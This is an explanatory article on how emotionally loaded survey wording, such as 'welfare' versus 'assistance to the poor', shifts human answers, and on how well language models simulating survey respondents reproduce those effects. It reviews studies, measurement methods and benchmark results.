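# How language models that simulate survey respondents react to emotional wording in questions

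## Loaded words in human polls and the idea of a simulated respondent

A wording effect is the difference in answers when researchers give two versions of a survey question to comparable groups. Some wording effects come from loaded terms, which carry approval, disapproval or emotion beyond the thing they name. Pollsters have measured these effects since about 1940. In the last few years, researchers have also begun to give survey questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with instructions to answer as a described person would. A model used this way is a simulated respondent. To test whether simulated respondents react to loaded terms as people do, researchers need human results for comparison. The results they know best come from a question about welfare.

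### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey (GSS) is a long-running survey of American adults conducted by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Since 1973 its interviewers have read out a list of national problems, including "welfare", and asked whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. In 1984 the GSS turned the list into a split-ballot experiment, in which each respondent was randomly assigned a wording. A third of the sample heard "welfare", a third "assistance to the poor" and a third "caring for the poor". From 1985 the survey dropped "caring for the poor" and gave each of the other two wordings to half of the sample.

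Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, reported the early results. In 1984, 24.6 percent said the country spent too little on welfare, while 64.0 percent said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. In 1985 the figures were 19.3 and 64.7 percent. Smith warned that a politician who saw only the welfare figures might decide that public assistance had no support and could be eliminated, while an administrator who saw only the other figures might make the opposite mistake.

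The gap has hardly changed since. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) combines fifteen surveys with some 29,300 respondents. In every survey, a smaller share answered "too little" for welfare than for assistance to the poor. The difference was 43.7 points overall, ranging from 38.3 in 1984 to 46.8 in 1987, with no statistically significant change over time. The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* describes the same contrast in the 2010 survey. For 2014, the poverty policy website TalkPoverty gives figures only for white respondents, of whom 58 percent thought the country spent too much on welfare and 16 percent too much on the poor. Canadians seem to dislike the word as well, according to a Policy Options article that drew on polls from 1984 to 2006.

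*Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) used GSS data on 20,783 people from 1986 to 2010 and found that the effect was strong even in small samples.

The size of the wording effect depends on who is asked and how. Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, repeated the experiment with 1,590 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They scored "too much" as 1, "about the right amount" as 0 and "too little" as −1, and the word "welfare" raised the average by 0.27. On the same scale, the GSS gap is about 0.8, in the same direction but roughly three times as large. Online workers tend to be younger and more liberal than the country, and they read the question on a screen, while most GSS respondents heard it from an interviewer. The experiment was not designed to test which of these differences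 matters. Any comparison between a model's reaction and people's therefore has to specify which people.

The welfare item is also unusual among the eleven whose wording the GSS varied. "The military, armaments and defense" and "national defense" drew nearly the same answers (a difference of 0.7 points over twenty years), as did "space exploration program" and "space exploration" (0.1 points). "Solving the problems of the big cities" scored 26.3 points higher than "assistance to big cities", and "improving the condition of Blacks" scored 7.0 points higher than "assistance to Blacks". Upbeat wording did not always help, since "education" scored slightly higher than "improving the nation's education system" in all fifteen surveys. This pattern would be hard to guess from the words alone. The small differences are nearly as useful as the large one for testing a simulation, because a model that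 shifted its answers by forty points with every change of wording would be wrong on most of the items even though it matched the welfare result.

One of the smaller effects weakened over time. "Halting the rising crime rate" drew more support than "law enforcement" throughout, but the difference fell from 12.8 points in 1984 to 4.6 in 2004. Smith suggests that as crime dropped in the 1990s, people may have noticed that the rate was no longer rising, but he could not test this. If he is right, how loaded a phrase is depends partly on when it is used, and a simulated respondent would need to react as people did in a particular year.

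### Which respondents the word moves most

The wording effect is large in every group that researchers have examined, but its size varies. In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Rasinski (1989) broke down the early GSS experiments by sex, education and ideology. The table gives the percentages who said "too little" for the groups that differed.

| Group and year | "Welfare" | "Assistance to the poor" | Gap in points |
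|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 1985 | 17.5 | 66.6 | 49.1 |
| Women, 1985 | 21.7 | 64.0 | 42.3 |
| High school graduates, 1986 | 18.3 | 64.8 | 46.5 |
| At least some college, 1986 | 23.5 | 57.3 | 33.8 |

The effect of the wording also varies by party. In *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, Bansak (2017) measured the share answering "too much", at the other end of the scale. The word "welfare" raised that share by 41.8 points among Republicans and by 32.9 points among everyone else. Because Republicans differ from other Americans in more than party, Bansak also compared them with people similar in education, income, type of town, racial attitudes and several other traits. The difference in the effect then shrank by about half.

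Racial attitudes may explain a large part of the remainder. Albertson and Jessee also asked four standard questions about racial resentment, and the word "welfare" had a much stronger effect on people who scored high on them. The result was similar whether those questions came before or after the spending question, which suggests that raising the subject of race did not by itself produce it.

A typical description of a simulated respondent gives age, sex, party and education. It rarely mentions racial resentment or what the person thinks of people who receive benefits, so a model has to infer these attitudes from labels such as "Republican". The model could produce the right average for Republicans and still be wrong about which Republicans a loaded word influences.

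### Forbidding and not allowing

In an older experiment, from 1940, the pollster Elmo Roper's organisation asked one group of Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and a comparable group whether it should allow them. Donald Rugg published the results in 1941 in *Experiments in Wording Questions*. In the first group, 46 percent said the speeches should be forbidden, while 62 percent of the second group said they should not be allowed. Excluding undecided respondents, the figures are 54 and 75 percent. Forbidding a speech and not allowing it amount to the same thing in practice, yet about a fifth of the people with an opinion seemed unwilling to forbid the speeches but willing to say they should not be allowed.

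Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the question in the 1970s for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). By then far fewer Americans wanted to suppress such speeches under either wording, but a substantial gap between the wordings remained. The gap was smaller on other subjects, shrinking to a few points for X-rated films and cigarette advertising. Later results have also been mixed. Bregje Holleman's 1999 meta-analysis of the published experiments found a real effect on average, but the effect varied so much that the average does little to predict the result for any single question.

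In the experiments Hans-J. Hippler and Norbert Schwarz reported in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), the forbid/allow asymmetry came mostly from people who did not care much about the issue, rather than from the harsh sound of "forbid", which is the usual explanation. Such people say no when asked whether to forbid something, because they have no wish to see it forbidden, and also say no when asked whether to allow it, because they do not want to endorse it. On this account, the effect depends less on emotion than on how indifferent people respond when asked to approve an action. Forbid/allow is therefore related to emotional wording but is not a clear case of it, and a model that failed to show the asymmetry might still react normally to a word like "welfare".

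### Why a word changes an answer

Older survey research treated loaded wording as persuasion. On this view, people without firm standards of judgment rely on cues in the question, so the answers of less educated and less committed people should change most. Rasinski contrasted this with a view from cognitive psychology, in which a person answers a question by interpreting it, retrieving some relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgment from them and fitting that judgment to the available options. A changed word can affect any of these steps, most simply the first, by changing what the person thinks the question is about.

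*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), by the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, is the best-known statement of this idea. It argues that most people hold a loose and partly contradictory set of considerations on each issue rather than a finished opinion, and that they answer from whichever considerations come to mind at the time. "Welfare" may remind someone of stories about fraud, while "the poor" may remind the same person of hungry children. The person may answer the two wordings differently, but neither answer is false and they have not changed their mind.

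Rasinski checked a prediction of the persuasion account and found little support for it, since college-educated respondents shifted more than less educated ones. On crime, switching from "law enforcement" to the wordings about halting or reducing crime raised the share answering "too little" by about 22 points among college-educated respondents and by only 3 among high school graduates. On big cities, the shift was 33 points among the college-educated and 19 among people who had not finished high school. He read most of the evidence as support for a shift in meaning, though he thought some of the smaller effects, where only a positive verb was added, looked more like persuasion. He also acknowledged that he had inferred what people were thinking rather than observed it.

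The indifferent respondents of Hippler and Schwarz were more affected by wording, but studies have not generally found that weakly held opinions are easier to move. Jon Krosnick and Howard Schuman examined 27 experiments in 1988 and found that people who called their opinion intense, important or certain reacted to most changes in a question about as much as people who did not. The clear exception was the offer of a middle option, which attracted people with weaker views. Some of what looks like a weak opinion may also be a failure to understand the question. *Survey Question Wording Effects* varied the wording of questions on the DREAM Act (a bill on young undocumented immigrants), Donald Trump's trade disputes and the Affordable Care Act, and tried to isolate the part of each difference that arose because respondents did not fully understand the question.

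Sometimes a change of frame has no effect, as in *Null Effects of Framing Welcoming Ordinances*, which starts from the same theory of considerations.

### Do the two phrases name the same thing?

The welfare experiment is evidence about emotion only if "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" refer to the same spending. Many scholars assume they do. Bansak calls welfare "simply another label for public assistance to the poor". On that assumption, connotation explains the whole 44-point gap.

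There are good reasons to doubt that respondents take "welfare" and "help for the poor" to mean the same thing. Marketplace's *What does "welfare" mean to you* (2013) explains that Americans usually use "welfare" to mean cash aid, which by then reached about 1.5 percent of the population, but sometimes also include food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and subsidised housing. Someone could reasonably want less of one programme and more help for the poor in general. Gregory Huber and Celia Paris argued in 2013 that respondents associate the two terms with different policies, an argument that Albertson and Jessee mention briefly.

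Smith's original analysis falls between these positions. He first tested whether "welfare" worked as a code word for race. If it did, racial attitudes should have predicted answers about welfare better than answers about the poor. They predicted both about equally well (average correlations of 0.228 and 0.237 in 1984, on a scale where 1 is a perfect association). But people who opposed more welfare spending tended to say their own taxes were too high, whereas people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely than others to say so. Smith concluded that "welfare" brings to mind waste and perhaps bureaucracy as well as need. The evidence is indirect, because the surveys had no question about government waste. The tax result for welfare also nearly disappeared in 1985, a year he regarded as an outlier. His finding on race is hard to reconcile with the later finding that racial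 resentment strengthens the effect, although the two studies used different questions, nearly forty years apart.

Two further results help to estimate how much of the welfare gap is emotional. Support for food stamps was as low as support for welfare in the polls that Smith collected, even though "food stamps" is the plain name of a programme. This suggests that part of the public objected to the programmes themselves and would have done so under a kinder name. The discarded third wording of 1984 provides better evidence. "Caring for the poor" is warmer than "assistance to the poor" but refers to the same beneficiaries, and in Rasinski's analysis it raised the "too little" answers from 64.1 to 69.6 percent. The comparison is imperfect because "caring" may suggest something more personal than a cheque, and it rests on one survey. Still, the effect of a change in feeling alone is probably nearer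 to five or six points than to 44, so the welfare gap is best read as a product of both feeling and meaning.

A language model might reproduce the gap because it has learned to associate the word "welfare" with contempt, or because it has learned, correctly, that the word tends to mean cash benefits. The two kinds of model would give the same answers to this item but could answer the next one differently.

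### Where emotion enters a question

In a poll question about spending on welfare, the emotionally loaded word is "welfare" itself, the name of what the money pays for.

An emotion word can also name *the feeling asked about*, as "worried" does in "How worried are you that someone in your household will lose their job?" Replacing "worried" with "angry" makes it a different question, so a change in the answers would not be a sign of bias. The difficulty for a simulated respondent is to report a plausible amount of worry for the person described.

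A question can also carry emotion in *the tone of the asker*. An interviewer might begin, "I'm sick and tired of this subject, but what do you think about spending on the poor?" The topic is described neutrally, and the emotion is the interviewer's. People may go along with an irritated interviewer out of politeness, or may get annoyed and resist. This matters more with chatbots, because developers train them to respond to a user's mood.

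The last kind is *an appeal to the respondent*, such as "Please think hard about this, because families are depending on your answer." Ordinary surveys also use appeals, mostly bland ones such as the assurance that there are no right or wrong answers. An appeal leaves the question itself unchanged, and any effect it may have comes through the respondent's effort or conscience.

The distinction matters because studies of people and of models have often tested different kinds of wording. The classic human experiments vary the name of the object or, with "forbid", the verb for an action, while tests of emotional language on models have often varied the asker's tone or added an appeal. If a model's answers don't change when the user sounds furious, we still can't tell how they would change in response to the word "welfare".

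### From a persona to an answer

To make a simulated respondent, a researcher first writes a persona, a description of a person that goes into the text the model receives. The survey question and the permitted answers follow. A short prompt might read:

> It is 1986. You are a 46-year-old married woman in Ohio. You finished high school, usually vote Republican and call yourself fairly conservative. Does the country spend too much, too little or about the right amount on welfare? Reply with one of those three answers.

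The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given everything in the prompt. The researcher can read the probabilities of the three answers directly, or have the software repeatedly draw an answer at random in proportion to them. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely answers come up. At zero, the program returns the most likely answer almost every time, which poorly represents a group of people who disagree.

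The researcher then does the same for many personas. A set of personas whose mix of age, sex, party and other traits matches that of a real population is called a silicon sample. To test wording, the researcher runs every persona twice, once with "welfare" and once with "assistance to the poor", starting afresh each time so that the model has no record of the other version. Suppose the woman from Ohio answers "too little" with probability 0.25 to the welfare question and 0.60 to the other. The wording effect for this persona is 35 percentage points, and the average over all personas is the simulated wording effect. Dividing this average by the human effect gives an effect ratio, where 1 is a match. The GSS instead compares two groups of people, because a person who hears both questions in a row is likely to notice and try to be consistent.

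How a simulated respondent reacts to a loaded word depends heavily on whether the model is a base model or an assistant. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Given the opening of an angry letter to a newspaper, it continues the angry letter. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it examples of good replies, collect judgments on which of two replies is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. The judges may be people or another language model, in which case the judgments are called AI feedback. A base model's reaction to "welfare" can come only from how people have written about the word. After post-training, the reaction also reflects what the judges preferred, which may include calm, balanced answers on political subjects regardless of the persona.

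*Out of One, Many*, by Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby, Nancy Fulda and colleagues (2023), made the method popular. It used GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, and turned the characteristics of real participants in American surveys into short first-person life stories for the model to continue. In one test, GPT-3 listed words describing Democrats and Republicans, and readers judged its lists to be human-written about as often as they did lists written by people. In another, it predicted how participants in the American National Election Studies had voted in 2012, 2016 and 2020, and its predictions correlated with their reported votes at 0.90 or above in each year. In the last test, characteristics such as party, church attendance and interest in politics on the whole predicted one another about as strongly in GPT-3's answers as in people's.

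Argyle and colleagues called this property algorithmic fidelity. They argued that GPT-3 contains many political slants rather than one, and that a suitable life story brings out the slant of a given group. They saw silicon samples mainly as a way to try out ideas and questionnaires before paying for interviews, and did not propose to do away with human samples. They also held that researchers must establish fidelity again for each model and each subject.

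Reactions to wording would matter when trying out a questionnaire, but none of the three tests compared two wordings of the same question. They show that the model could link kinds of people to opinions. A model trained on a great deal of text about how Republicans vote might do this very well and still be far off on how many of them would change their answer if the interviewer said "the poor" instead of "welfare".

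## Three claims and how to tell them apart

Researchers who have compared models' reactions to wording with people's have come to three different conclusions.

The most optimistic claim is that simulated respondents *reproduce* human wording effects. Training text contains many complaints about welfare cheats and many appeals on behalf of the poor, so a model given a suitable persona should react as such a person would. The effect ratio, which is the simulated wording effect divided by the human one, would then be close to 1. Much of the evidence supports a weaker version, in which a simulation correctly predicts the direction of effects and which ones are large or small. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), for instance, GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results of 70 American survey experiments.

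On the second view, simulated respondents *exaggerate*. The wording shifts their answers in the same direction as people's answers but too far, so the ratio is above 1. A label such as "conservative Republican" may act as a stereotype, so that nearly every persona with that label turns against spending when the question uses the word "welfare", although real Republicans differ considerably.

The third view is that simulated respondents *flatten and distort* wording effects. They may react too weakly (a ratio between 0 and 1) or in the opposite direction (a ratio below 0). They may also react to things that people ignore. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), typing errors and scrambled letters shifted the answers of all nine models. The same model can barely change its answers when a question uses the word "welfare" but change them when a word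 is misspelled.

### Measuring the reaction

In a split-ballot experiment, an arm is a group that receives one wording. The wording effect is the average answer in one arm minus the average answer in the other. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the average is the share who said yes, so the effect is in percentage points.

Effects are hard to compare directly between a yes/no question and, say, a seven-point scale. Researchers therefore often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. When 60 percent say yes, the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, so a fall of 10 percentage points is about 0.20 standard deviations.

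The choice of standard deviation matters because simulated answers usually vary less than human ones. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate residents of the Baltimore area and found an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 among actual residents. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, dividing the simulated effect by the simulated standard deviation, rather than the human one, would inflate it by about 30 percent with numbers like these. Dividing both the simulated and human effects by the human standard deviation avoids this problem.

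Percentages stop at 0 and 100, which limits how large the effect ratio can get. The human gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" is about 44 points, so no model could score above 2.3 on that item even if every persona changed its answer. On a question where the wording shifts people's answers by 2 points, the ratio could reach 50. Very large ratios therefore come from questions where the wording hardly affected people, and a ratio means little without the human effect beside it.

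### Direction, order and size

Suppose three wording changes shift people's answers by 1, 2 and 3 points and simulated respondents' answers by 5, 10 and 15. The simulation gets the direction and order of the effects right, and the correlation between the human and simulated effects is 1, but every simulated effect is five times too large. If the simulated answers had instead shifted by −3, −2 and −1 points, the correlation would still be 1, but every direction would be wrong.

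*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) replays an experiment by Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Mummolo in which people read a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. Personas built from ordinary demographic traits and run on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, reproduced the pattern of effects with a correlation of 0.85. But on the topic of the message, people's responses shifted by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, while the simulated respondents' shifted by 0.64. Someone could cite the correlation as evidence that models reproduce human reactions, or the larger shifts as evidence that they exaggerate them.

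The effect came closer in size to the human one when each simulated person also had lasting disagreements with the typical views of their party. On Qwen it fell to between 0.39 and 0.48, while the correlation stayed above 0.8. On Google's Gemma it fell from 0.45 to 0.31, still three times the human effect. These results are for persuasive messages, which are related to loaded wording but much longer than a single word.

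Some researchers instead count how often a simulated effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as the human one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe the largest such exercise, in which Cui and colleagues reran 156 psychology and management studies with language models. The models matched up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had *not* been significant in people. Significance depends on sample size as well as on the effect, and a researcher can always run more personas, so this method makes a simulation that reacts to everything look more accurate than it is.

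A researcher choosing which questions to keep might only need a model to rank them correctly. Bafna and colleagues registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before the survey went out, and the predicted ranking by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the real one. Individual averages could still be well off. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated residents put the difficulty of finding an equivalent home at 0.59 and the real ones at 0.40. Each question had only one wording, so the study gives no evidence about wording effects, but it does show how noise in human data limits any comparison. When Bafna and colleagues split their human respondents into random halves, the two halves ranked the questions almost identically by average answer (a correlation of 0.98). Their rankings by the difference between conservatives and liberals correlated at only 0.35, so even a perfect model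 would correlate imperfectly with a ranking that noisy.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Researchers give two wordings of a yes/no question to 500 people each, and then to 500 simulated respondents each.

| Share answering yes | Wording A | Wording B | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Simulated respondents | 70% | 40% | −30 points |

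The effect ratio of 3 is only an estimate of how much the model exaggerates, because a different 500 people per arm would have given a somewhat different human effect. The standard error of the human effect, which measures this uncertainty, is √(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 3.1 points. With 95 percent confidence, the human effect lies between about 4 and 16 points. If it is 16, the model exaggerates by a factor of about 2, and if it is 4, by a factor of nearly 8.

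*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) describes Fieller's method, which accounts for noise in both the numerator and the denominator. Here it gives a range of 1.8 to 7.9. The whole range is above 1, so the experiment shows that the model overreacts, but the estimate of how much is very imprecise.

Running a million simulated respondents would narrow the range only to 1.9 to 7.8, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample. With 5,000 human respondents per arm and the same percentages, the range would narrow to about 2.5 to 3.7. Adding personas only gives a more precise measure of how this model responds to this prompt. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the true share is 40 percent and the model's is 60. A confidence interval computed from a handful of simulated answers is wide enough to include the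 true share. By about 18 answers the interval is too narrow to include it, and every further answer makes the wrong figure look more certain.

### When people hardly react

If the people in the example had moved only from 52 to 50 percent, simple division would give a ratio of 15. But the human effect would be 2 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the true effect could be zero or even in the opposite direction. Fieller's method would then put the ratio anywhere above about 3.6 or below about −7. Franz explains that the range has no outer limit whenever the denominator is not clearly different from zero, and that methods that always produce a finite range can be badly wrong. Researchers also cannot safely drop such questions and report the rest as usual, because the stated confidence level no longer holds for ratios selected in this way.

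The human effect is often close to zero. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), framing had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds on any topic. It did affect Gemini 3 Flash on universal basic income and weight-loss drugs, Claude Opus 4.6 on basic income, and Llama 3.3 on the drugs. The models failed to simulate people in these cases, but dividing by a human effect that may be zero would not measure the failure. The General Social Survey has similar items. People's responses to its two wordings for space exploration differed by 0.1 points, so a model that moved by a harmless 2 points would get a ratio of 20. For such items, the difference in points between the simulated and human effects is the better measure.

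### Placebo changes

A ratio near 1 can also occur by chance. If a model's answers shift widely whenever anything in the prompt changes, some of the shifts will happen to resemble human wording effects. Researchers can check for this with a placebo change, one known not to move human answers, such as a typing error. Suppose replacing "assistance to the poor" with "welfare" moves the simulated answers by 40 points, close to the human figure, and misspelling "spending" moves them by 35. The match on "welfare" would be very weak evidence that the model had learned anything about the word.

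Researchers also need to look at placebo shifts one question at a time, because shifts up and down across a hundred questions can average out to nearly zero even when the result for each question is unreliable. Running the identical prompt twice gives another baseline, since randomly sampled answers will differ a little anyway.

A neutral change of name is a better placebo for loaded terms than a misspelling, because a model that doesn't react to typing errors might still react to any new phrase. The General Social Survey's paired wordings for space exploration and for military spending would serve well, since they hardly changed people's answers.

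A placebo shows whether a reaction is specific to the wording, but checking whether the reaction is the right size requires a comparison with human respondents. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) examined a question about using a "short-form OTT service". In Korea, "OTT" suggests subscription services such as Netflix. Removing the term and naming YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead moved the simulated answers by tens of percentage points. Nobody put both versions to people, so we can't tell whether this was an overreaction or whether Koreans' answers would have moved as much, since the new wording made clear what the question covered.

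### Why matching the percentages is not enough

In the worked example, 55 percent of people and 55 percent of simulated respondents say yes when the two arms are combined. A researcher who checked only the overall figure would find a perfect match and miss that the simulated wording effect is three times too large. Most polls use a single wording, and matching its result doesn't show whether the simulation would match people's answers to any other wording.

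Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used small, older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with eleven messages and exercises about climate change. They measured how far each participant's simulated answer was from the real one, and the error in the estimated effect of each message or exercise. The two kinds of error were almost unrelated across countries (a correlation of 0.10). The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions fitted to the human data, but their errors in the effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors.

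Choosing a prompt because it produces realistic answers could make the estimated effects less accurate. The prompt that brought individual answers closest to the real ones included the answers of six similar participants, and it made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine comparisons. For an outcome based on a task that earned real trees, Claude's average error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Whole messages may behave differently from single words, but in both cases an effect is the difference between two arms, and a simulation can be close to the real answers in each arm and still get that difference wrong.

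### The Artificial Societies Benchmark

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into eleven tests in three groups. It compares nine recent models with twenty sets of human data. The company Artificial Societies funded the work, and most of the authors are affiliated with it. *Internal validity* covers how answers change when a question is repeated, paraphrased or presented differently. *Construct validity* covers whether the items of a psychological questionnaire relate to one another as they do in people. *External validity* covers the percentage of respondents choosing each answer, the accuracy for groups and individuals, the effects of experiments, and the structure underlying the answers. There is no overall score or pass mark, so good results on one test cannot offset poor results on another.

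Separating these claims is useful because a program can match human answers closely and still be unable to react to a loaded word. On a personality questionnaire, a small program drew each answer at random from the human percentages, with no information about what the questions meant. About 5 percent of its answers would have had to move to another option to match those percentages perfectly, compared with 38 to 70 percent for the models.

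For experiments, Chidichimo and colleagues calculate the difference between arms for people and for the model, then subtract the human effect from the simulated one. They report this error instead of a ratio so that the result is still usable when people hardly react. Their most detailed example comes from Finland, where adults rated policy arguments from 0 to 10 and the study varied who was said to be making them. The messenger is part of a question's context, so this example is related to emotional wording but does not test it.

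Across 24 comparisons between messengers, the human effect averaged 0.52 points, regardless of direction. A researcher who assumed that the messenger made no difference would therefore have had an average error of 0.52. Five of the nine models did better than that: Grok 4.3, DeepSeek Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and, narrowly, Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen, Gemma and Claude Opus 5 did worse. Grok had the smallest average error, at 0.23 points, and Claude the largest, at 1.10. In individual comparisons, the simulated effects were sometimes too small, sometimes too large and sometimes reversed.

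A simpler experiment gave equally mixed results. The 2024 American National Election Studies reversed the order of the answers to a question about attention to politics, which lowered the share of people choosing one of the end options by 4.4 percentage points. The table includes the effect ratio for the four models whose shifts the paper reports.

| | Change in share | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|
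| People | −4.4 points | |
| Mistral Small | −10.6 points | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.3 points | 0.07 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 points | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 | +0.5 points | −0.1 |

Mistral exaggerated the effect, GPT-5.6 Sol and Scout understated it, and Qwen shifted very slightly in the opposite direction. The human estimate, based on 1,630 people, has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 4 points, almost as large as the shift itself. The exact ratios of model to human shifts therefore deserve little weight.

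When people answered two equivalent versions of a question about values, they gave the same answer about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. The models in this test had no personas, but the result suggests that recent models can be too stable as well as too easily disturbed. The benchmark also reran Albertson and Jessee's experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", using personas based on 512 of the original participants. This is its most direct test of a loaded term, but the paper reports no separate results for it.

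## The case that models reproduce wording effects

The case for this view starts with the models' training text, which includes decades of speeches, letters to newspapers, news reports and online arguments about welfare, crime, taxes and immigration. People who want to cut a programme often use a different name for it than people who want to protect it. To predict the next word in such text, a model has to learn which complaints, examples and conclusions usually follow each name.

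The idea that models reproduce wording effects fits Zaller and Feldman's theory of considerations. If "welfare" reminds people of stories about fraud, a model that has learned that such stories tend to accompany the word could produce the same shift in answers without having any feelings about welfare. The persona gives the model more information, since a retired Republican and a young social worker are likely to write differently about the same benefit.

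The argument mainly supports the weaker version of the claim, that models reproduce the direction and order of wording effects, and gives less reason to expect them to get the size right. Training text mostly records the views of people who care enough about welfare to write about it. It contains much less from people who have hardly thought about the subject, and almost nothing about how many of them would change their answer if an interviewer used a different word.

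### Seventy survey experiments

The largest body of evidence for this version comes from survey experiments of many kinds. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 experiments with nationally representative American samples. The experiments included 476 effects and 105,165 participants. All were preregistered, meaning the original researchers had recorded their plans before collecting data.

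The team gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text that one group of participants saw, and the question those participants answered. GPT-4 then estimated how that person would respond. The team repeated this for a representative range of personas in each group and calculated the effects as in a human experiment.

The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, so a straight line fitted to the predictions would account for about 72 percent (0.85 squared) of the variation in the measured effects. Some of the remaining variation is chance in the human results, which no method could predict. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, uses an archive of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation was again strong, and prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did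 well.

GPT-4 also predicted the results as well as or better than human forecasters, according to the working paper. The *Nature* version describes its performance as similar to that of their pooled forecasts, which is a demanding standard because averaging many guesses partly cancels individual mistakes. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts worked better than either alone. This suggests that the two make somewhat different mistakes, so a pollster could benefit from using both.

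A harder test used 15 megastudies, experiments that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies are closer than the main archive to the task of choosing between several wordings of one question, because their treatments are all meant to change the same outcome and the differences between them may be small.

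Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found a similar level of skill on a single large experiment about emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, against 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Emotion was part of the experiment's subject, so the result is weak evidence about emotional wording, but it shows how much the ability to predict human reactions can differ between two generations of model. The models were also forecasting a study's results, which a model might do well without being able to answer convincingly as any particular person.

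The main weakness of GPT-4's predictions was that they were too large. According to Bickley, the predicted effects in the 70 experiments were about twice the size of the real ones. That error is acceptable to someone who only wants to know which of two messages will work better, but it is a problem for someone planning a human experiment, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants.

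It is difficult to say how much of this evidence concerns wording, because the abstracts give the number of experiments and effects but not how many experiments changed only the words of a question. Bickley describes the materials as "experimental messages and survey questions". A message usually gives people new reasons or facts, while replacing "assistance to the poor" with "welfare" gives them neither. The correlation of 0.85 is therefore evidence about a related manipulation. It shows that GPT-4 could often predict which pieces of text would change Americans' answers most, but one changed word gives a model far less information than a paragraph of argument.

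### Rerunning experiments with the original participants

In those tests, GPT-4 simulated hypothetical Americans. Other researchers have built a persona for each real participant in an experiment, which lets them check whether the model correctly predicts which participants react, as well as the average reaction.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. A control group of 278 saw only the headlines, and the other 244 also saw a label from an AI system, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Hoq and Weninger turned every rating into a prompt containing the headline, any label, the participant's political affiliation and, where available, other details such as age and education. They ran the prompts on GPT-5.2 and two much smaller models,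 Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, and analysed the answers with the same statistical tests as the human ratings.

The table shows three of their comparisons. The first is how much higher people rated headlines that favoured their own political side than those that favoured the other side. The second, partial eta squared, measures how much of the variation in ratings is explained by whether a headline had a label. The third compares the models' and people's changes in rating across 63 combinations of headline, political group and label.

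| | Own side minus other side, in points | Variation explained by labels | Correlation with people's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.003 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.002 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 | about 0 | 0.168 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on all three, and its ratings changed by about the right amount. This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view because it covers the size of the changes as well as their direction. However, labels affected liberals, moderates and conservatives slightly differently in the human sample, and GPT-5.2 showed almost no such difference.

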